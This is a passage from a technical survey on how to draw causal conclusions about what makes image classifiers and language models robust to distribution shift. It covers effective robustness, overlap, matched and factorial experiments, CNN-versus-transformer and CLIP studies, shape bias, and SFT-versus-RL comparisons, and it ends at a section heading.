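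A researcher can correlate a property with effective robustness instead of raw OOD accuracy, so that a training method that improves accuracy everywhere doesn't look robust for that reason alone. But confounding remains if the training method also affects OOD accuracy other than through ID accuracy.

### Models with different training data

Effective robustness can also be misleading when models have different training data, because it is then unclear which test set is ID. Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models mostly appeared to have higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared to have higher effective robustness when the ID test set was made from YFCC.

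Both results have the same explanation. A model does worse on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison. Earlier work, including *Accuracy on the Line*, fitted lines mainly to models with the same training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports no clear line on several OOD test sets when the pool includes models trained on many different datasets, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline models.

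Shi and colleagues replace the line with a plane that uses accuracy on two ID test sets, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

To fit it, they trained additional models on mixtures of the two datasets. The table gives average effective robustness over four OOD test sets, in percentage points. LAION here is a sample of 15 million captioned web images.

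| Comparison | Models trained on | One ID test set (ImageNet) | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

In the comparison with LAION, adding the second predictor raised the share of variation in ImageNet-R accuracy that the fit explained from 22% to 98%. A second predictor always improves a fit at least slightly, but this increase is far too large to be explained by that alone. The plane was also usually more accurate for models that weren't used to fit it. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average error fell from 22.6 to 2.6 points, but for other models that the researchers fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining on LAION, the error on sketches rose from 4.8 to 7.5 points.

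The corrected score measures only whether a model is more robust than its accuracy on both kinds of image would predict. Accuracy on images like LAION's is partly a result of training on LAION, so controlling for it can remove a benefit of the data from the score. Training on LAION can therefore be useful even when effective robustness is zero.

The method also requires knowing each model's training data, which developers often keep private. It assumes that the ID test sets are more similar to each other than to the OOD data, and it needs many extra models to fit the plane. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it, kept an average effective robustness of 4.7 points in the LAION comparison. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about it because they could not say exactly what its training distribution was.

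### Correlations among OOD test sets

Even after researchers control for ID accuracy, a model that does unusually well on one OOD test set may not do well on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven other datasets at several points during fine-tuning.

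For each OOD dataset d, they fitted a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and calculated the residual at each checkpoint t:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{ind}}\big), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}\big(\mathbf{e}^{d_1}, \mathbf{e}^{d_2}\big)$$

Here s is accuracy. The residual is similar to effective robustness, but its baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of other models. The second formula is the partial correlation between accuracy on two OOD datasets, controlling for ID accuracy. Comparing checkpoints of the same model also keeps architecture, model size and pretraining fixed, so differences in these can't produce the correlation.

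The partial correlations had no consistent sign. The same two OOD datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Using larger models or a different fine-tuning dataset did not make the pattern more regular, and the results changed little when the researchers fitted straight lines instead of curves.

Part of this inconsistency may be noise. On three of the seven datasets, the OPT models fine-tuned on MNLI scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On PAWS, for instance, their averages ranged from 46.3% to 48.6%. When accuracy stays near chance, its residuals are mostly random, and so is the sign of their correlation with anything else. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent observations than checkpoints. Boglioni and colleagues studied only one task and could not rule out that the models had seen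 some of the test data during pretraining.

Still, some differences between the datasets are too large to be noise. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. A property that correlates with OOD accuracy on one of these datasets might not correlate with accuracy on the other, even if researchers control carefully for training.

### The overlap condition

Every method in this section needs some models that share a training method but differ in the property. Statisticians call the general requirement overlap, or positivity. For every training method m in the comparison and every level x of the property under study,

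$$p(x \mid m) > 0$$

In words, models with that level of the property must be possible under each method. The six invented models violate this condition because the standard models have property values from 0.2 to 0.4 and the adversarially trained ones from 0.5 to 0.7. A regression that adjusts for training method still estimates a loss of 2 points of robustness for every 0.1 increase in the property, and predicts a robustness of 22% for a standard model with a property value of 0.6. No standard model in the pool has a value above 0.4, so this prediction depends entirely on the assumption that the same linear trend continues above that value.

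Estimates become less precise as overlap shrinks. If R² is the share of the property's variance that the training method explains, the standard error of the adjusted slope b is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\text{Var}(X)\,(1-R^2)}}$$

where σ is the scatter of robustness around the fitted lines and n is the number of models. An R² of 0.77, as in the six-model example, makes the standard error about 2.1 times as large as it would be if property and method were unrelated. An R² of 0.99 makes it ten times as large. At 1, the formula divides by zero, and collecting more models of the same kind doesn't help.

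In the series of adversarially trained ResNet-50s with budgets from 0 to 8/255, shape bias rises with every increase in the budget, so the rank correlation between the two is exactly 1. The partial rank correlation between shape bias and PGD accuracy, controlling for budget, is therefore undefined (0/0). These six models can't show whether shape bias affects PGD accuracy independently of the budget.

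Overlap can also fail for several training choices at once. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) examined more than 200 image classifiers. It counted a model as robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on OOD data. Three models in the main comparison met this standard for natural shifts: BASIC, ALIGN and the largest CLIP model. All three had a contrastive objective that matches images with text, at least 400 million training examples, a large network and enough training to reach high accuracy.

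The evidence does not fully support Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that a model reliably fails to become robust if any of the four is missing. Their definition of robustness already includes high accuracy, so every robust model had to have it. An objective that matches images with text also needs captioned images, so models trained with it usually differ from other classifiers in their training data too. Adjusting the published scores cannot separate the effects of two choices that always occur together.

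Researchers can sometimes create the missing combination of training objective and data. Shi and colleagues trained models with CLIP's objective on ImageNet's photographs by turning each image's class name into a caption.

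## Experiments that hold the training method fixed

Researchers who train the models themselves can decide which combinations of training choices to compare. In a matched experiment, they vary one factor, keep everything else the same, repeat each run with several random seeds, and put the same effort into tuning each method. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the factor they varied caused the difference.

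### Seeds and tuning

Comparing one run of each method assumes that a second run would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this assumption for language-model training recipes by changing only the seed. Scores varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar accounts only for which test questions were sampled.

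If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs and each of two methods gets n runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) trained three architectures on three image datasets, with 50 runs for each of the nine combinations. The standard deviation of test accuracy across runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. Both extremes came from the same architecture, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on different datasets, so a noise estimate from one dataset may be badly wrong for another. With one run per method, the margin of error for comparing two methods is 0.4 points at the smallest standard deviation and 1.9 at the largest. Reducing the larger margin to half a point takes 15 runs per method.

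Some robustness measures are far noisier. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, which counts an image only if a proof rules out any harmful change within a budget. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst networks were 83% apart.

Unequal tuning can also make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose accuracy across random hyperparameter settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 settings averages 3.7 points above the mean, while the best of five averages only 2.3 points above it. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and five for the old one should therefore expect the new one to win by 1.4 points even if it is no better.

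Equal effort can mean an equal number of trials or an equal amount of computing. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses equal computing, which reflects users' computing limits but leaves fewer trials for networks that are slow to train.

### Two architectures and two training methods

A factorial experiment varies two or more factors and trains a model for every combination. *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) reports enough combinations for a small example. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images for two architectures, each trained with and without stylized images on 20 ImageNet classes.

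| | Ordinary images | With stylized images | Gain from stylizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 62.7% | 80.3% | 17.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.5% | 72.2% | 15.7 |
| DenseNet's lead | 6.2 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other. It is about 16.7 points for stylizing and 7.2 for architecture. The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

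$$(80.3 - 62.7) - (72.2 - 56.5) = 1.9$$

An interaction of zero would mean that stylizing helps both architectures equally. An interaction combines the noise of four averages rather than two, so its margin of error is √2 times as wide as that of a simple difference. With one run per combination and a standard deviation of 0.69 points, the margin would be 2.7 points, so an interaction of 1.9 points could be noise. Mummadi and colleagues report no repeated runs.

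A collection of downloaded models might contain only the DenseNet trained on ordinary images and the MobileNet trained with stylized ones. The MobileNet is 9.5 points better, which is the 16.7 points gained from stylizing minus the 7.2 points lost with the smaller architecture. Researchers can't separate these two effects without the other two models, the DenseNet trained with stylized images and the MobileNet trained on ordinary ones.

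In the same networks, shape bias and robustness were positively correlated when training varied but negatively correlated when architecture varied. On 400 cue-conflict images, stylizing raised the number of shape decisions by 99 in both architectures, from 55 to 154 in DenseNet and from 90 to 189 in MobileNet. Switching from DenseNet to MobileNet also raised the number, by 35, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

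### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use self-attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Several early studies found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these studies had compared networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. A typical study compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with 86 million.

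They instead paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the two had almost the same accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

Their clearest reversal came from an attack that pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. Under this attack, ResNet-50 was 19.7% accurate and the transformer, DeiT-S, was 47.7% accurate. But DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 had not. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and RandAugment, its accuracy rose to 52.4%. Differences in augmentation could therefore account for the transformer's entire 28-point lead.

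PGD accuracy also became nearly equal, but only after a change to the architecture. After adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 scored 32.26% and DeiT-S 40.32%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function used in DeiT-S, raised its score to 40.27%. An activation function is part of the architecture, although Bai and colleagues describe this change as adopting the transformer's training recipe. The result therefore shows that a network can be this robust without self-attention, but not that training caused the original gap.

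On OOD images, DeiT-S stayed ahead. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks and the scaled corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

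In Bai and colleagues' results, training explains more of the transformer's advantage than they concluded. They credited its self-attention-like architecture and said training mattered little, but the best training recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C and 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gap on Stylized ImageNet. The gap on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50s misclassified.

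A year later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues rejected the explanation based on self-attention in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2022). They trained networks that required similar amounts of computation with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, so that only architecture varied. They gave convolutional networks three other features of transformers: an input layer that cuts the image into large patches, filters that cover a wider area, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

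These changes reduced the ImageNet-C error of the best of the four modified designs from 47.9 to 40.9, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 42.9% to 48.7%, compared with 41.9% for DeiT-S. Results varied little over three seeds. However, the researchers tried many variants and kept those that did best on the robustness benchmarks, while they used DeiT-S as published. The experiment shows that a convolutional network can match this transformer without self-attention, but not which family would do better if both received the same search.

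Later comparisons have not produced a general winner. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, could be as robust as the leading transformers of the time. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on generated images that shift gradually toward, for example, heavy snow or a cartoon style, and divides each model's increase in error by AlexNet's. ConvNeXt scored 0.686, where lower is better. The transformer ViT-B/16 scored 0.926 with one training recipe and 0.610 with the newer DeiT-3 recipe, so whether it did better than ConvNeXt depended on how it was trained.

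### Language supervision and training data in CLIP

CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but the original CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP differed from those models in the size and content of its training data, its use of captions, its loss function and its use of text prompts at test time. Any of these differences could explain the smaller drop.

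Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the effect of captions from the effect of images. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs and trained ResNet-50 models on these photographs, some with CLIP's objective and the captions, others as ordinary classifiers with the class labels. The CLIP models roughly followed the same line as other ImageNet models, so captions alone gave no clear gain in effective robustness.

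Fang and colleagues also tested the reverse case, keeping CLIP's kind of data but removing most of the language. They trained a network on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. The network achieved accuracy similar to CLIP's without a language model. They concluded that the diversity of the training images causes almost all of the robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images that nobody has labeled.

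The first experiment is small by CLIP's standards. Its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so it could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in stronger models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a slight advantage for CLIP over classifiers trained on the same mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings and other domains. The researchers suggest that captions carry more information than class labels. Both kinds of model became more robust as the domains became more diverse, which supports the main conclusion of Fang and colleagues.

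In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which uses no text, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture and schedule. With a linear classifier on top, CLIP scored 53.0% on ImageNet-V2 and DINO scored 53.5%, but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% compared with 54.1%).

This is weak evidence about the source of CLIP's robustness because Liu and colleagues fitted the classifiers with labeled data, which hides the effect in question. Tested this way, the official CLIP and DINO models both lose 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many images. The smaller drop that made CLIP famous appears when it classifies images using text prompts alone.

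CLIP's robustness might also come from near-copies of the test images in its training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Models trained on the remaining data did not do significantly worse and were still far more robust than ImageNet models of the same accuracy, so near-copies can't explain most of the effect. But the remaining data could still include less similar sketches and paintings, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from having seen those styles.

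Testing every combination of architecture and training method doesn't guarantee a matched comparison. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared a ConvNeXt and a transformer under supervised and CLIP training. The two architectures were similarly robust on average. The CLIP models had more shape bias than the supervised ones but were less accurate on most of the robustness benchmarks. But the supervised models had been trained on a different dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, whose classes these benchmarks share, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP's objective caused the difference. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the training data.

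### Domain-generalization algorithms with equal tuning

Domain-generalization algorithms train a model on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, to help it do well on a new one. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the available domains together.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with specialized algorithms on seven datasets. It gave each algorithm the same network, the same augmentation and a random search over 20 hyperparameter settings, and repeated the whole search three times. No algorithm beat ERM by more than about a point on average. Much of the progress that earlier papers had reported probably came from stronger networks, better tuning or a more favorable way of choosing the final model.

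"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. A researcher who chooses them by accuracy on the test domain uses information that a real user wouldn't have.

Giving every algorithm 20 trials can still favor ERM, because algorithms with more hyperparameters have a larger space to search. The study is therefore a good guide to what a team with a limited budget can expect, though it is less certain evidence of each algorithm's best possible performance.

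Improving the data may help more than improving the algorithm. The 2025 experiments on CLIP and supervised classifiers used DomainNet, one of the seven datasets, and both kinds of model did better when trained on a wider variety of domains.

### Variants of adversarial training

Many researchers have proposed changes to the original adversarial training method. One of the best known, TRADES, trains the network to classify the unaltered image x correctly and to give similar predictions for the attacked image x′:

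$$L = \text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x')\big)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how far apart the two predictions are, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that a network's robustness on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as its robustness on training images keeps improving. When they stopped training at the peak, the original method matched nearly all the later variants, including TRADES. Earlier comparisons had therefore exaggerated the variants' advantage, because they used a baseline that had trained for too long.

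*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with basic settings that differed between published implementations. A slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero, could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points. That drop is larger than many of the improvements papers had attributed to new methods.

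Even with more careful tuning, the variants still perform differently in some settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets with both TRADES and the original method, tuning the hyperparameters separately for each configuration. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. Convolutional and hybrid networks benefited most, while the two methods were about equal for transformers, so a study of transformers alone would have missed the difference.

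Two factors can coincide even in a large factorial design, as another of the study's findings shows. Among adversarially pretrained networks, the best results usually came from fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. But all of these networks had been pretrained with the original method, so switching losses always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. The benefit may therefore come from TRADES rather than from the switch. Adding networks pretrained with TRADES would separate the two effects.

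### Raising shape bias directly

Mummadi and colleagues tested whether shape bias causes robustness by raising it in two ways, with stylized images and with edge maps, which show only a photograph's outlines. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, and all the networks had about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table gives the number of shape decisions on 100 cue-conflict images and accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

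| Training images | Shape decisions | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 64.69% |
| Stylized | 34 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylized | 62 | 71.55% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 78.96% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape decisions, but corruption accuracy fell slightly. The most robust network had the second-fewest shape decisions. Across all six networks, the Spearman correlation between shape decisions and corruption accuracy is −0.14.

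The first four rows form their own factorial design, which crosses image type (photographs or edge maps) with stylizing. On average, stylizing added 16 shape decisions and raised corruption accuracy by 11.4 points. Using edge maps instead of photographs added 28 shape decisions but lowered corruption accuracy by 4.3 points. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylizing helps because it is a strong augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is a byproduct.

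The training was not perfectly matched. The baseline trained for 100 epochs and the others for 150. In the second half of training, edge maps had a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs, while stylized photographs had full weight. The low weight might have limited what edge maps contributed. But stylized edge maps had the same weight, and the network trained with them had a corruption accuracy 9.8 points higher than the one trained with plain edge maps, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation.

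In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) tested a much wider range of interventions by training a separate ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes. They tested each network on 17 sets of altered images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on the five sets with changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and worse on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that more shape bias does not generally make a network more robust to corruptions.

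The positive trend for style results partly from the experiment's design, because one of the five style sets consists of the same cue-conflict images that Golpayegani and colleagues used to measure shape bias. Leaving that set out of the average would give a fairer test. Each augmented training set was also twice the size of the original, so networks trained on one saw twice as many images as the baseline did in the same 40 epochs. Some of their gains over the baseline may come from this longer training, which affects comparisons between augmentations much less.

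### Why interventions have side effects

Changing the training to raise shape bias changes other things too. If an intervention raises the property by Δx, the change in robustness is

$$\Delta y = \beta\,\Delta x + s$$

where β is the effect of one unit of the property and s is the combined effect of everything else that the intervention changed. A single intervention gives one equation with two unknowns, so it can't determine β.

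A second intervention, training on edge maps, tests whether the side effects can be ignored. Compared with ordinary training, stylized images added 23 shape decisions and 12.95 points of corruption accuracy. If there were no side effects, each added shape decision would raise accuracy by 0.56 points. Edge maps added 35 shape decisions, so they should have raised accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy fell by 2.7. Either stylizing has large benefits apart from shape bias, or edge maps do about 22 points of harm that happens to cancel the benefit of shape bias. The second is hard to believe, since the edge-map network was about as accurate as the others on ordinary photographs. But the experiment can't exclude a small positive effect of shape bias.

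Using several interventions with different side effects gives stronger evidence than repeating one. If a property really improves robustness, robustness should tend to rise with it, whichever intervention researchers use to increase it. Shao and colleagues followed this reasoning in the spatial frequency experiment described earlier, where they changed which frequencies the networks relied on without training them to imitate the brain.

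Raising shape bias through training may also reorganize much of the network as a side effect. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) examined 50 ResNet-50s that had the same architecture and training data but different training methods. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values and measured how much the network's predictions changed, on a scale from 0% to 100%. For one layer in the third stage, the average change was 36%, but in a network trained with PixMix it was 95%. Adversarial training made the early layers more important as the attack budget grew. Modern training recipes also made early layers more important and deeper ones less important.

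Changing only a few weights doesn't isolate shape bias either. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned only the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers. Fine-tuning on stylized images raised its shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400, and its accuracy on stylized images from 42% to 68%. Fine-tuning on blurred images raised its accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%. They infer that ordinary networks already contain shape-based and robust features but make little use of them. If so, one small adjustment can strengthen many features at once, only some of which concern shape.

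### When one recipe suits one architecture better

Holding the recipe fixed removes one form of unfairness but can introduce another. Neither recipe was neutral when Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with the transformer DeiT-S. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with DeiT-S's optimizer. When they trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, its PGD accuracy fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about level with ResNet-50's 32.3%, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.6 points.

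Whether to share a recipe depends on the purpose of the comparison. A shared recipe shows what would happen if a team replaced the architecture in its existing training pipeline. Tuning a recipe for each architecture shows which architecture is better when both are trained well, but the difference then includes the effect of the recipes. Bai and colleagues report that ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C was 7.6 points higher than the transformer's when ResNet-50 used the transformer's recipe, and 4.3 points higher when it used the best recipe they found for it.

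Results from one architecture may also fail to transfer to another. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, training on photographs blended with stylized edge maps gave 1.3 points more corruption accuracy than training on stylized photographs in ResNet-18, but 2.2 points less in MobileNetV2. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that small networks gain more from the stronger augmentation, but without repeated runs, some of the reversal may be noise. The finding that edge maps raise shape bias without improving robustness is better supported, because it also held in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

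Testing for such differences takes a lot of compute. An experiment with five architectures, four training methods and 15 seeds needs 300 runs before any tuning, and each run of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much compute as a standard run. Most researchers therefore have to choose between more seeds and more conditions. Golpayegani and colleagues tested 39 augmentations with one run each, which is enough to reveal a broad trend but not to rank augmentations whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

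## Language models: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model families

Many university laboratories can train an image classifier on ImageNet from scratch, but few can train a large language model that way, so most researchers start from one that a company has already trained. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training makes the base model better at following instructions and solving problems. Developers often keep the data for both stages private, so researchers who compare finished models may not know which training choices the models share.

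### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. SFT minimizes the first of these quantities and RL maximizes the second:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big], \qquad J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

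Here x is a prompt, y* its reference answer, π the probability that the model gives to an answer, and r the reward.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time, and the prompt states which rule applies. In the navigation task, the model must follow directions through city streets, answering with compass directions during training and with words like "left" and "slightly right" at test time. Other tests change the city or the color of the cards.

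All the runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Chu and colleagues first trained it with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for both. The table shows success rates in percent, except for the new direction words, where it shows the share of correct steps.

| Task and change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
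|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved on the starting checkpoint in every test, and more SFT made it worse, but some of the differences are small. The scores in the last row are consistent with a test of only 18 routes, with 3 successes for the starting checkpoint, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT, so the decline after SFT may be a single route.

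SFT and RL used the same architecture, starting weights and amount of computing, but the model learned from different information in each. During RL, the model received feedback from a checking program on whether its answer was right, and it could try again. In the text version of the card game, RL gained 5.99 points with up to ten checks per problem but only 0.48 points with one. Feedback therefore accounts for much of RL's gain on that task, but it does not explain SFT's loss of accuracy.

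### Fixed prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with other models and asked why SFT fails. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the rule in the prompt because it never changed during training. To test this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a new rule but scored its answers by the old one. It succeeded 68% of the time, almost as often as on the original task (71%), so it was still following the old rule.

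They then varied the rule during training, added written reasoning to the reference answers, or did both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
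| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rules largely fixed the problem when face cards counted as 5, but hardly helped with the values Chu and colleagues used. Those values also require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training problems never contained. Written reasoning accounted for most of the improvement there. Lin and colleagues attribute much of SFT's apparent failure to fixed prompts, but the lack of written reasoning mattered more in this test.

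The new comparison is also unbalanced. Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with RL, so the successful SFT models were imitating an RL-trained one. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including the OOD ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their RL run with Llama solved only 43% of the original puzzles, compared with 99% for SFT with reasoning. The RL model had not learned the training task, so its poor OOD scores in that game are weak evidence about how well RL generalizes.

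### Matching the number of answers

An RL run usually samples several answers to each prompt, while an SFT dataset often contains only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this difference explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general reasoning benchmarks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. They then made SFT datasets that matched the RL run in four ways.

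| What SFT shares with the RL run | Training examples | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | About 15,000 | Worse than RL |
| Number of prompts that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than with all prompts |
| Number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| Total number of answers | About 138,000 | Comparable to RL |

The largest dataset includes about 98,000 answers with the wrong final result. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers help because some of their intermediate steps are correct. SFT did better than RL when it used a mix of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

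They attribute the effect of dataset size to rare solution methods. A language model labeled 138 methods in the answers, and larger datasets contained more of the uncommon ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used uncommon methods more often in other subjects. But the number of methods rose with the number of examples, so the comparison doesn't show that variety matters more than quantity.

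Part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten possible answers, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. With matched prompts, SFT on that model's answers gave 19.4%, and SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B gave 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model that scored 1.1% probably failed to give its answers in the expected format. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) distinguishes learning something that transfers from keeping abilities the model already had. Many comparisons of SFT and RL measure how well models keep existing abilities, often starting from models that have already had other post-training.

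### What remains of RL's advantage

The replies refute the claim that SFT can only memorize. With varied prompts, written reasoning or enough answers per prompt, SFT can generalize about as well as RL on these tasks. The claim that RL generalizes better than SFT as commonly practiced has held up better. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently better for legal translation, and cites similar results for document classification and medical questions, where RL led by 8 points on OOD data. A team choosing between two ready-made pipelines can use such results even if the pipelines differ in their data.

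They are less useful for finding out why RL works. In both replies, the best SFT results depended on answers from a model trained with RL. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the answers RL produces rather than from how it updates the weights. But SFT did not replace RL in these experiments, because an RL run had to be completed first. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks to the data for an explanation, and tries to narrow the gap in models that handle images and text by filtering the SFT examples.

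### Training on the test task

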